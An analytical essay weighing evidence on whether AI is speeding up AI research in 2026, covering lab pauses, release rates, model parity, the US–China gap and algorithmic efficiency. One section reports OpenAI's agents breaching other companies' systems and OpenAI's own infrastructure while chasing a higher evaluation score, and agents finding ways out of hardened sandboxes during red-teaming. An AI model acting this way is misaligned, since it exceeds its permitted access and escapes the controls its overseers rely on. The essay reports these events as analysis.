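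The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it entirely loses access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. The forecast comes from unnamed sources and depends on how strictly the United States enforces its new rules.

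A company can run short of chips no matter how much of its research AI agents do. Heavy automation may make the shortage more noticeable, because agents can produce more ideas and code than the company has chips to test. OpenAI expects computing power to become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. A delay caused by a chip shortage is therefore useful evidence about acceleration, because it shows that something other than labour limits the pace of research. But it is poor evidence about how much of the labour AI can do.

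### OpenAI's pause in July and August 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

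*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described a pause in frontier training. OpenAI gave a narrower account, in which it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and continued other research. Some of the paused work resumed under stronger controls, while the rest stayed on hold.

On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure. It shut down the container service, the software that runs each training task in a separate space, and later restored it with many more restrictions. Reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work. Over the next two and a half weeks, most of the computing power used for experiments with Astra-class models went to testing the new safeguards.

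Separately, on 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, then unreleased, might have "critical" cyber capabilities under OpenAI's safety policy. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reports that the model might be able to find unknown software flaws and write attacks for them on its own. OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments and delayed its wider release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, lists the breach and Astra's abilities as the two reasons for concern.

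The cause is well supported, because the breach affected other companies and is known from more than OpenAI's explanation of its schedule. It also counts against the argument from delay, because OpenAI restricted Astra on the grounds that it might be too capable, and faster progress makes this kind of delay more likely.

Agents also helped end the restrictions. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment before it resumed frontier training. The agents found new paths to the internet and ways to escape hardened virtual machines. Better agents might therefore make security pauses shorter as well as more frequent.

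### Where the computing power went

When one model was restricted, most of its GPUs were shifted to other models. In the week after 7 August, OpenAI cut the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models by 59.2% and raised the allocation to other models by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the cut.

OpenAI did not give the size of either allocation, but these percentages determine the ratio between them. If A is the earlier allocation to Astra-class models and O the allocation to all the others, then

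0.172 × O = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

so O is about 2.9 times A, and Astra had been using roughly a quarter of the total. Out of every 100 GPUs, Astra-class work lost about 15 and other models gained about 13. The total fell by only about 2%.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* goes further than the data allow when it treats these figures as evidence that a restriction achieves little, even inside a company that wanted it to work. The restriction cut work on Astra, the model it covered, by more than half, and a GPU moved to an older model may contribute less to the frontier than before. But some training methods that researchers develop on other models will also work on Astra later.

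The figures cover one week and only the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed. That work had already shrunk after 20 July, so other teams may have had unusually many projects waiting for chips. A restriction lasting months might leave more capacity unused once those projects finished. Still, the week shows how a model can fall behind schedule while the company's research continues at almost full scale.

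### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy. He added that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

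Anthropic had no incident to point to, so its explanation depends more on the company's word than OpenAI's does. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to attribute the delay to caution rather than technical trouble. But two facts support Amodei's account. Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on the ECI earlier in November, so the delay did not follow an obvious failure. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) also reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety projects, which it would be unlikely to do just to disguise a late model. The evaluators now embedded at Anthropic may be able to check the reasons directly.

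The delay does not affect Anthropic's current models. It would affect releases only when the next generation is due, and someone looking only at release dates then might mistake a decision made in 2026 for slow research in 2027.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by very little, because research and development continue while pretraining is delayed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median estimate of 2 to 3 days and considers this slightly too low.

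Releasing a model six weeks late can postpone later research progress by only a few days. Suppose the new model would make research 6% faster than the current one. If researchers get it 42 days late, they lose 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days, of progress. This assumes that training of later models still starts on time. If every later training run also slipped by six weeks, or if the delayed model were the first dangerous one, the postponement could be much longer.

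Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead over a rival while hardly changing the date by which AI becomes dangerous.

Restrictions on using new models have a larger effect in the same forecasting model. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, and Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

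| Restriction | Milestone | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |

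A waiting period temporarily keeps each new AI model out of the feedback loop, so the lost progress adds up with each generation. Gould and Bostock still find the effect small compared with the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of figures come from the same model, so they don't independently confirm each other, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high.

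Progress did not visibly slow during the year of these pauses. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer. Larsen, Lifland and Westover see a remarkable acceleration over the past year or so in OpenAI's published graph of pretraining loss (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). But OpenAI's summer pause affected reinforcement learning, which the graph does not measure, and Anthropic's delay was too recent to have had much effect. Progress might have been faster without the pauses.

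### Which companies release models more often

Faster releases should count as evidence of automation if delays count as evidence against it. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, made this argument on 19 June 2026, writing that even very limited self-improvement should lead a company to release models, products and harnesses more often. He wrote that this appeared to be happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but at no other developer.

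SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested the claim the next day by counting major models from five companies since early 2023. It left out minor updates, products and harnesses.

| Company | Major models since early 2023 | In the year to June 2026 | Trend in the annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 6 | Roughly tripled |
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 | More than doubled |
| Google | 8 | 4 | Flat until a rise in spring 2026 |
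| Meta | 7 | 0 | Falling |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 2 | Steady |

The data fit Mollick's description fairly well, but the numbers are small. The increase from two models a year to six could be due to chance. If eight releases fell at random into two equal periods, the later period would get at least six about one time in seven.

A second count supports the claim about Anthropic and OpenAI. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) lists 67 models released by seven developers between March 2023 and July 2026. Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026. OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 and then 35.

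The two counts conflict on Google. SwiftAlerts found a burst of releases in the second quarter of 2026, while Segreto found that the average gap between releases had widened that year. Segreto's figure of 29 days for Anthropic also implies more than 12 releases a year, twice as many as SwiftAlerts counted. The two counts cover different periods, but much of the disagreement probably comes from what each counts as a separate major model. By November, Google DeepMind's chief was crediting AI for faster Gemini releases, so Mollick's exclusion of every other company may be out of date.

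The timing is a bigger problem for Mollick's explanation, because the gap at both leading companies roughly halved between 2024 and 2025, when agents still did little of the research. Something else must have caused most of that first halving, and it could have contributed to the next one too. SwiftAlerts itself suggests more money, better management or a decision to release more often.

### Why release counts mislead

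Segreto attributes part of the change to developers releasing smaller updates throughout the year instead of saving their improvements for an annual flagship. A company can make this switch only once, and it increases the number of releases without speeding up research.

By METR's estimates, Anthropic's releases became four times as frequent, but each brought about half as much improvement, so the pace of progress only doubled. At the earlier pace of about 15 points a year on Anthropic's version of the ECI, a model every 116 days adds about 4.8 points. At the recent pace of about 29 points a year, a model every 29 days adds about 2.3. The comparison is rough because METR included unreleased models and its periods do not match Segreto's calendar years.

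Counting releases across the whole industry is even more misleading. Segreto finds that the average gap between frontier releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 in 2026, and that most of the fall came from more companies releasing frontier models. If eight companies each release a model every two months, a new one appears about every week, even if no company has become faster.

Release counts also miss models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's researchers were running experiments with Astra while its wider release was on hold. If a company kept its best model for its own research, outsiders would see fewer releases while that research might be speeding up. A company could also release several finished models at once and appear to have accelerated long after it finished the work.

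### Delays that would count as evidence

| Cause of the delay | Would automated research make it less likely? | What the delay is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| A training run fails or disappoints | Yes, if agents can prevent or repair the fault | Limits on automation, if the company already had strong agents |
| Too few chips | Only partly, by making experiments and training cheaper | A bottleneck that limits acceleration |
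| A safety or security problem | Not necessarily, since more capable models may need more safeguards | Rising capability, and safety work that still takes time |

Anthropic's safety delay is some evidence that AI cannot yet do all the work of alignment and security research quickly. If agents could reliably do this research on their own, Anthropic might not have needed six weeks and more than 100 reassigned staff. We can infer little from the delay about how much agents contribute to making models more capable.

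To test the original argument, outsiders would need an example of a technical failure at a company with strong agents, enough chips and no safety reason to wait. They would also need to know how long the company took to find and fix the fault. If a failed run in 2027 took as many months to fix as Orion's did in 2024, despite heavy use of agents, that would be good evidence that people or training time still limit the pace of development. The company's internal log of the failure would be much better evidence than the release date, which also depends on how ambitious the model was and when the company chose to sell it.

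## Near-equal models from competing developers

In November 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were about equally capable on the ECI. This parity, which outsiders can observe, suggests another argument that automated research is still some way off. A company whose AI systems did most of its research would pull far ahead of rivals that still relied on people, because its models would improve much faster. No company has pulled far ahead, so none has such systems.

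The argument does count against an extreme acceleration at one company. If two companies were level and one began to improve at ten times the usual rate of 14 points a year, it would be more than 30 points ahead after three months. That is more than the 24-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2, and no public model has such a lead. A smaller acceleration, such as the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic, would be much harder to see.

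### The leading companies

Much of the evidence for parity comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares the developers' best scores in March 2026. Anthropic led with 1,503 points, followed by xAI (1,495), Google (1,494), OpenAI (1,481) and two Chinese developers, Alibaba (1,449) and DeepSeek (1,424). The top four were within 25 points of each other, compared with about 97 points in the previous year's report.

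Arena scores work like chess ratings. If one model is d points ahead of another, the chance that a voter prefers its answer is about

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI therefore means that voters would choose its model 53% of the time. Its 79-point lead over DeepSeek means 61%.

Stanford HAI also reports that the best closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) led the best open-weight model by 0.5% in August 2024 and by 3.3% in March 2026. These percentages mean little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the 3.3% lead to about 2% without changing the predicted votes. The closed model's expected share of votes against the open-weight model rose from 51% to 57%.

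Arena can make models look more alike than they are. Two models may both answer an everyday question well, even if only one could repair a failed training run. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that developers can raise their scores by adapting models to the platform.

The ECI uses harder tests, but it also showed the leading American companies close together. In May 2026, Epoch AI scored the best public models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta between 155 and 159. Each score had a confidence interval 10 to 12 points wide, so the order of the four companies was uncertain.

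Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the ECI in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither did Epoch AI's own work tasks as well as Epoch would expect of an employee.

Models with similar overall scores can also have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compared the previous pair of leading models, which scored 166 and 164 overall. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. A company could therefore lead in the skills that matter most for AI research without leading by much on the ECI.

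Google was further behind by November, at least on one difficult test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and AI research itself. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3%, Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, and Google's best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9%. If every task counts equally, the top two models were about six tasks apart, which could easily be chance, and Fable 5.2 was about 11 tasks ahead of Gemini. Safety filters lowered the top two models' scores in some fields, so Google's deficit may be larger than these results show.

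### How far behind the other developers are

The gap between two developers can be expressed in points or as a lag, the time since the leader first reached the follower's current level.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average 3 months and about 7 ECI points behind the best models overall. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at 4 months and the gap at 8 points, with a confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. The increase is weak evidence that the gap widened, because the first estimate is an average over almost three years and the second covers only five months.

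The 4-month figure also depends on a generous rule. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's main score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to 6 months. That figure fits the measured 8-point gap better, since a gain of 8 points takes about 7 months at 14 points a year.

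Chinese companies now make most of the best open-weight models. According to Epoch AI, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

Open-weight models lag further behind on tests that developers cannot see. Across 17 benchmarks in the spring of 2026, they were about 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public test questions or on tasks that closely resemble them. But the measured lag on private benchmarks could be somewhat too high, because some testers run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores.

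By DeepSeek's own results, its V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the lag at about 8 months, using tests that included private ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a lag of about 6 months for another Chinese open-weight model. Some of the results in that assessment show why models can appear equal on public tests.

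| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME (school mathematics competition) | 98.6 | 100 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, private) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (attacking a web browser's code) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All three models scored close to the maximum on the first two tests, so those tests could not show much difference between them. The gaps were larger on the other two. Secrecy can't fully explain this, because one of those tests, ExploitBench, is public. In July it was still hard enough to separate the models, but it did not stay that way for long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 100% on ExploitBench and 98% on the hardest tier of a research mathematics test.

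### What happens when the leader speeds up

A lag in time can stay the same while the gap in capability grows. Suppose two companies each improve by 14 ECI points a year, and the follower is 4 months behind. The gap is 14 × 4/12, or about 4.7 points. The leader then automates much of its research and doubles its pace to 28 points a year.

If the follower can copy everything the leader does, it will speed up four months after the leader. With both then gaining 28 points a year, the gap settles at 28 × 4/12, or about 9.3 points, and the lag is still 4 months. If the follower cannot copy the leader and continues at 14 points a year, the gap grows by 14 points every year.

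| | Gap at the start | After 4 months | After 12 months | Lag after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company speeds up | 4.7 points | 4.7 points | 4.7 points | 4 months |
| The leader doubles its pace and the follower copies | 4.7 points | 9.3 points | 9.3 points | 4 months |
| The leader doubles its pace and the follower cannot copy | 4.7 points | 9.3 points | 18.7 points | 8 months |

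The last two cases look identical for the first four months because the follower is still catching up with models from before the leader sped up, so whether it can copy the newer ones doesn't matter yet. A short lag is therefore poor evidence that the leader has not accelerated recently. The gap would also stay the same size despite the acceleration if the follower learned to copy twice as fast, because a 2-month lag at 28 points a year is again 4.7 points.

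*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared open and closed models in June 2026 using an index of benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching an OpenAI model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already reached 60. The short lag and sizable gap could both be explained by the leader speeding up or by a single large improvement.

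### Why automation might not produce a visible lead

By late 2026, agents were doing a growing share of the research at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If automation speeds up both companies equally, neither will pull ahead. Parity can therefore show that neither has a large advantage over the other from automation, but not how much of their research is automated. How fast the best ECI score rises is better evidence of the amount of automation, although it does not identify the cause of the rise.

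Two companies can have equally capable models even if one has sped up, because that company may have started from behind. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's best model of November 2025 scored about 150, while OpenAI's best model of December scored 154. In April 2026, Anthropic's best public model was still about 3 points behind, but by November the two companies were level. Acceleration could have helped Anthropic catch up, and a comparison using only the November 2026 scores would not show it.

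#### Ideas and staff

Companies also learn from each other. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that several developers built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. It also notes that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Researchers talk to each other and change jobs, and knowing that a method works encourages others to spend money on finding it.

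These exchanges work in both directions, so they help explain why the leading companies stay close to each other. They explain less well how a much smaller developer keeps up, because the leaders can copy its ideas too. Copying also takes time, since even a developer that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that developers are copying leading models faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading model of each. They find that this time roughly halved with each era, including a drop from 8.5 months for reasoning models to 4.8 months for agents.

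The halving depends on which model marks the start of an era. Cloutier and colleagues start the agent era with Claude Opus 4.5, although GPT-5.2, released less than three weeks later, scored higher on their tests. Starting the era with GPT-5.2 would make the improvement much smaller, because an open-weight model took 6 months to match it. Matching the first model of an era is also easier than matching the current leader, which is usually a newer and stronger model by then.

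#### Distillation

A weaker developer can learn from a rival's ideas, and it can also train its own model on the answers of the rival's stronger model. This method, called distillation, doesn't require knowing how the rival built its model.

Epoch AI describes how DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller models that had started out much weaker. A version with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, compared with 97.3% for R1, but only 62.1% on graduate-level science, compared with 71.5%. Distillation transferred almost all of R1's mathematical skill but less of its broader knowledge. This took around 4 billion tokens of answers. MiniMax, one of three Chinese developers that Anthropic accused of distilling its models, may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude.

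Distillation could hide a leader's acceleration because each stronger model the leader releases gives rivals better answers to train on. If automated research made Claude improve twice as fast, a rival that trained on Claude's answers would speed up too, even if people still did all its research. The rival's models would remain a few months behind.

Distillation helps a developer catch up with the leader but not overtake it. It can't copy a model that the leader keeps to itself, and it can't fully replace reinforcement learning. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer reach a given capability with several times less computing power, but not ten times less.

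#### Computing power

That estimate matters because some followers have less than a tenth of the leaders' computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now trading as Z.ai) combined.

The difference in computation has affected capability less than one might expect. On Epoch AI's rough estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet Kimi K2.5 scored within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months later. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If doubling computation adds the same, using an eleventh of the computation should lower the score by about 16 points. General progress in methods during those months would make up about 3 of them. After subtracting the remaining 2-point gap, about 11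 points would have to come from unusually good methods, distillation and training aimed at the benchmarks.

Computing power could also keep the leading companies level. If it mostly determines how good a model is, companies with similar computing budgets will produce similar models even when one makes much better use of agents. But Epoch AI expects that in the next few years, companies that can run more AI researchers may pull further ahead even if their computing power relative to competitors stays the same.

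#### Unreleased models

Public comparisons leave out whatever a company uses only internally. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026. If so, it released Fable 114 days later. That delay equals about 4 points of progress at 14 points a year, or about 9 at Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 points a year on its own version of the index.

OpenAI also held Astra back during the summer, so both companies had unreleased progress and the public comparison may still have been roughly fair. It would become misleading if one company kept its best models for research while the other released them. Automated research would make this more likely, because a model that speeds up its developer's research may be worth more to the company as a research tool than as a product.

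### Signs of divergence in 2026

A lead in a single month is weak evidence of divergence, because whichever company released a model most recently tends to be ahead. Stronger evidence would have several features:

- The gap in points keeps growing after both sides have released new flagship models.
- The lag in months grows too, which would suggest that followers can no longer copy quickly enough.
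- The change appears on difficult private tests, and the tests stay the same throughout.
- The gap grows faster than differences in computing power can explain.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not diverge from each other in this way in 2026. Google's position is less clear. It was level with them on Arena and the ECI in the spring and well behind on GDPx in November. GDPx did not exist in the spring, so these results do not establish a trend. Kan and colleagues also write that Google's progress has sped up in the past few months. If Anthropic keeps improving twice as fast as before and Google does not, the gap should become obvious during 2027.

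Chinese developers seemed to be catching up with US developers until the autumn. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%.

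Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July, looked close to the frontier on the tests Moonshot chose. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 of these tests, and Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the most recent frontier models in cybersecurity. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open-weight models 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity, so part of the apparent convergence was probably due to the choice of tests.

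The gap between Chinese and American models then widened sharply. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that by 8 December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places on the Artificial Analysis index. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was 18 points behind Fable 5.2. In January, the best Chinese model had been 4 points behind the leader.

Part of that change comes from a new version of the index, which gives 60% of the weight to questions that are not public and more weight to complex agent tasks, where Chinese models do worse. But the gap also grew from 12 to 18 points in just over a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1. New models, rather than new tests, seem to have caused that increase.

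This is the best evidence of divergence in 2026, but it covers only a few weeks in which Anthropic and OpenAI both released flagship models. It also doesn't show that automated research is the cause. Huxiu mentions the American companies' use of agents, but also cites an estimate that OpenAI has more than 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek. American restrictions on chips and distillation are also tightening. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that these pressures could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, a gap still within the range of the past three years.

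The next major Chinese releases will be a better test. If they match American models from four to eight months earlier, the gap in December was probably part of the usual cycle. If they are more than 14 months behind, the lag will be longer than any Epoch AI has recorded since 2023. Researchers would then have to determine how much of the lag came from automated research and how much from the chip shortage.

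## Small models that match larger predecessors

A developer with few chips can follow the leaders partly because each level of capability takes less computing power to reach over time. The usual example is scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. In 2022, scoring just under 70% required a model as large as Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Two years later, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini scored 68.8% with 3.8 billion parameters. Microsoft ran it on an iPhone, according to the company's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024).

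The cost of training fell by much less than the size of the model. Training takes roughly this many operations:

6 × parameters × training tokens

| | PaLM | Phi-3-mini | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 540 billion | 3.8 billion | 142 times fewer |
| Training tokens | 780 billion | 3.3 trillion | 4.2 times more |
| Training operations | 2.5 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^22 | 34 times fewer |

Microsoft trained on more than four times as much text, which offset part of the saving from the model's smaller size. Training computation still fell 34-fold over two years, or a little under sixfold a year. Running the smaller model also takes much less computation, because computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

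Using PaLM as the baseline also overstates the progress. DeepMind's Chinchilla, another 2022 model, scored 67.5% with 70 billion parameters, because DeepMind trained it on far more text per parameter. Phi-3-mini was 18 times smaller than Chinchilla and took about an eighth of the training computation.

### Cases from 2026

Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B beats the company's earlier Qwen3.5-397B on coding, according to Neoteric (2026), a website that covers running AI models locally. The newer model has about a fifteenth as many parameters. The saving in computation may be smaller, because many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion parameters but uses 3 billion for each token.

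BestHub's *Two‑Year‑Old Chinese Forecast Gains Global Consensus* reports that Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, matched the previous year's Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the training computation. This is evidence of more efficient training, but not necessarily of a smaller model. Both cases come from secondary sources, and the first covers only coding.

### How small models catch up

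| Method | How it helps a small model | Does it need a larger model first? |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | Spends limited capacity on useful material | Often, to filter or write the text |
| Longer training | Gets more out of each parameter | No |
| Distillation | Teaches the model to imitate stronger answers | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Strengthens behaviour that scores well | No, if a program can check the answers |

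Phi-3-mini relied on the first two. Microsoft filtered web pages by how educational they were, removing details such as the result of a particular football match to leave more of the model's capacity for reasoning, and added text written by larger models. It also trained Phi-3-mini on almost 900 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.4 for PaLM. Training a small model for this long takes more computation than reaching the same score with a somewhat larger model, but each use of the small model costs the developer less.

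Distillation can save even more. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training computation, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The 3% excludes the computation used to train BERT. Efficiency estimates usually make similar exclusions, so they show how little computation a developer needs to repeat an achievement after someone else has done the earlier training.

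Small models can therefore improve because larger ones have improved, even if training methods stay the same. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical essay, suggests that this is the main reason it costs less each year to run a model of a given quality. But shrinking a model does not automatically make it efficient for its size. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) found that the compressed models they tested usually achieved less per parameter than the originals.

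### Estimates of the trend

Xiao and colleagues measure efficiency by "capability density":

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score, divided by the model's own number of parameters. A model with 4 billion parameters that does as well as a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 2. Across 29 open models and five benchmarks, the natural logarithm of the highest density rose by about 0.007 a day. The highest density therefore doubled every ln 2 / 0.007 = 99 days, or 3.3 months, which is about twelvefold a year. A later version of the analysis covers models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, as Tsinghua University reports in *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

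The law describes parameter counts, so it does not directly show how much compute training takes. A developer who halves the parameters and doubles the training text uses just as much compute to train the model. The reference models that Xiao and colleagues trained had at most about 0.8 billion parameters, so the effective size of a much larger model is an extrapolation.

Epoch AI instead measures how long frontier performance takes to reach models that run on one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500. In August 2025, it estimated a lag of 6 to 12 months. For instance, a Qwen3 model with about 30 billion parameters scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025, just above OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. GPT-5 scored 69 a week later. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to specific benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer.

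Other estimates measure how quickly the training computation needed for a given capability falls. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that it falls about threefold a year. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is sixfold a year. The Epoch AI essay lists both, and its author's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Part of the uncertainty comes from the false assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which could bias the results substantially in either direction.

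The highest of these estimates started a dispute on the forum LessWrong. In *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, Scher (2025) took several scores on the Artificial Analysis index and measured how quickly the training computation needed to reach each one fell after the first model reached it. It fell 57-fold a year on average, with a median of 16-fold, but the results for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold.

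A commenter objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were inflating the result. Comparing later models with an inefficient one exaggerates progress. Scher removed both, which lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the objection. The commenter still thought the estimates were too high, because newer models are more closely tuned to benchmarks and because reasoning models save training computation partly by using more computation for each answer.

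The two then predicted how much less computation it would take by September 2026 to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model from a year earlier. Scher predicted a 20-fold reduction and the commenter about 13-fold. So they disagreed more about how much of the reduction to call algorithmic progress than about its size. Artificial Analysis has since changed its index, which makes the predictions harder to score.

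### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

All these estimates describe progress as a single annual rate, which assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in small and large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training small models with and without various improvements made since 2012.

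In small runs, the improvements they tested reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for other improvements, such as better data, raised this to about 76. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a factor of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023.

Much of the gap may come from one change, the replacement of an older design called the LSTM by the transformer. At a modest level of accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer, and at a higher level it needed 29 times as much. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the training runs of 2023, the total gain was:

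352 (transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The first two factors grow with the size of the run, so a developer could measure rapid "algorithmic progress" just by using the same transformer design in larger and larger runs.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the trend from the LSTM experiments, which used fewer than 10^17 operations, to runs about 100,000 times larger. They also left out reinforcement learning and did not test data improvements themselves. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found this kind of scale dependence negligible in published results, but it included no controlled experiments.

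A model with few parameters can still benefit from these gains if its training run is long. Training Phi-3-mini took 7.5 × 10^22 operations, more than the 1.3 × 10^22 that Gundlach and colleagues use to represent 2023. Developers with small training budgets gain much less.

Scale dependence would also make automated research harder. An agent that tests ideas in small runs might underrate a method that would help far more in a large one. Even the transformer's advantage was much smaller in small runs. Scale dependence matters less for improvements in data, which account for a large part of recent progress according to the Epoch AI essay. In the year before the essay, models kept improving without much growth in training computation, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

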